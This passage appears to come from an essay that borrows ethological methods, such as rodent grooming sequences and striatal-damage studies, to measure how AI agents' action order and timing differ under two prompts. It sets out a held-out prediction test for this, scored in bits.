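Grooming provides a cleaner separation. *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice* (Berridge, Aldridge and colleagues, 2005) describes a chain of up to 25 movements that rodents perform in four phases: small strokes around the nose, strokes by one paw, large strokes by both paws, then licking of the body. Once a chain has begun, each further movement can be predicted with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. In earlier experiments, rats with damage to the striatum could no longer complete the chain properly, although their individual movements were unimpaired. *The Striatum Organizes 3D Behavior via Moment-to-Moment Action Selection* (Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues, 2018) similarly reports that such damage randomizes the sequence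 of short movements in mice.

The mutant mice in the 2005 study had 170 percent of the normal level of dopamine in the striatum and showed the opposite effect. They completed more of the chains they started and were more likely to resume at the right place after an interruption. A tally of strokes and licks would be a poor way to detect either change. But movements can be intact and still change in frequency, and the mutants also started about 25 percent more chains in the laboratory. Even here, the evidence is better that order can fail separately from the movements themselves than that a time budget would have stayed the same.

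### A test on held-out runs

A reader with labeled runs under two prompts can measure how much order and timing add by predicting which prompt produced each held-out run, first from behavior frequencies alone and then with order and timing included. In a similar test on animals, *Quantifying free behaviour in an open field using k-motif approach* trained a classifier to tell drug-treated rats from controls by their recurring movement patterns, and compared it with classifiers that used standard features.

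With agents, the test could go as follows:

1. Collect equal numbers of runs under each prompt on the same tasks, and set some runs aside.
2. From the remaining runs, estimate a time budget for each prompt. Score each held-out run by how much more probable its steps are under one budget than under the other, and convert the score into a probability for each prompt.
3. Add a second score that compares the run under the two prompts' transition matrices.
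4. Add a third score for timing, based on bout lengths and on separate time budgets for the early, middle and late parts of the run.
5. Repeat with different runs held out until every run has had its turn.

Reducing each kind of information to one score matters because a predictor that takes 100 separate transition probabilities as inputs and has only 40 runs of data would mostly fit noise. The weights that combine the scores must also be estimated only from the training runs.

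A suitable score for the predictor is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct prompt. Guessing scores 1 bit per run. Suppose using frequencies lowers the score to 0.70 bits, adding transitions lowers it to 0.52 and adding timing lowers it to 0.50, for gains of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.02 bits. If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits, 40 runs give a standard error of 0.06, so the gain from transitions would be convincing but the gain from timing would not. Repeating the whole procedure with the prompt labels shuffled among runs shows what gains chance can produce.

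These figures also give a lower bound on the divergence over whole trajectories. With equal numbers of runs, the best possible predictor lowers the average log loss by exactly the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of runs. Apart from sampling error, a real predictor can't lower it by more. In the example, the divergence between the two prompts' trajectories is therefore at least about 0.5 bits, and the test shows how much of that comes from each kind of information.

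For Agents A and B, predictions from frequencies alone would be right half the time however long the runs were, and predictions from transitions would be right 98 percent of the time after six steps. Agents A and C have identical average time budgets, but C's long bouts make its budget vary more between runs. In runs of 200 steps, the share of testing has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points for C and 1.6 for A. A flexible classifier given only frequencies could use this difference in variation to tell the agents apart, even though it results from a difference in persistence. The simple score in step 2 can't, because it compares each run with the two average budgets, which are the same.

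The order in which the scores enter also matters, because information that two scores share counts toward the one that enters first. Starting with frequencies, the simplest measure, means that anything transitions add is information the frequencies could not supply.

Holding out every run of some tasks, or of some prompt wordings, shows whether the differences carry over to new ones. A final predictor can use the transcripts themselves as input, with the prompt and the agent's commentary removed so that only actions and results remain. If it does much better than the label-based scores, the agent's behavior under the two prompts differs in some action that the ethogram doesn't yet list. The runs that only the text-based predictor gets right are the ones to read first.
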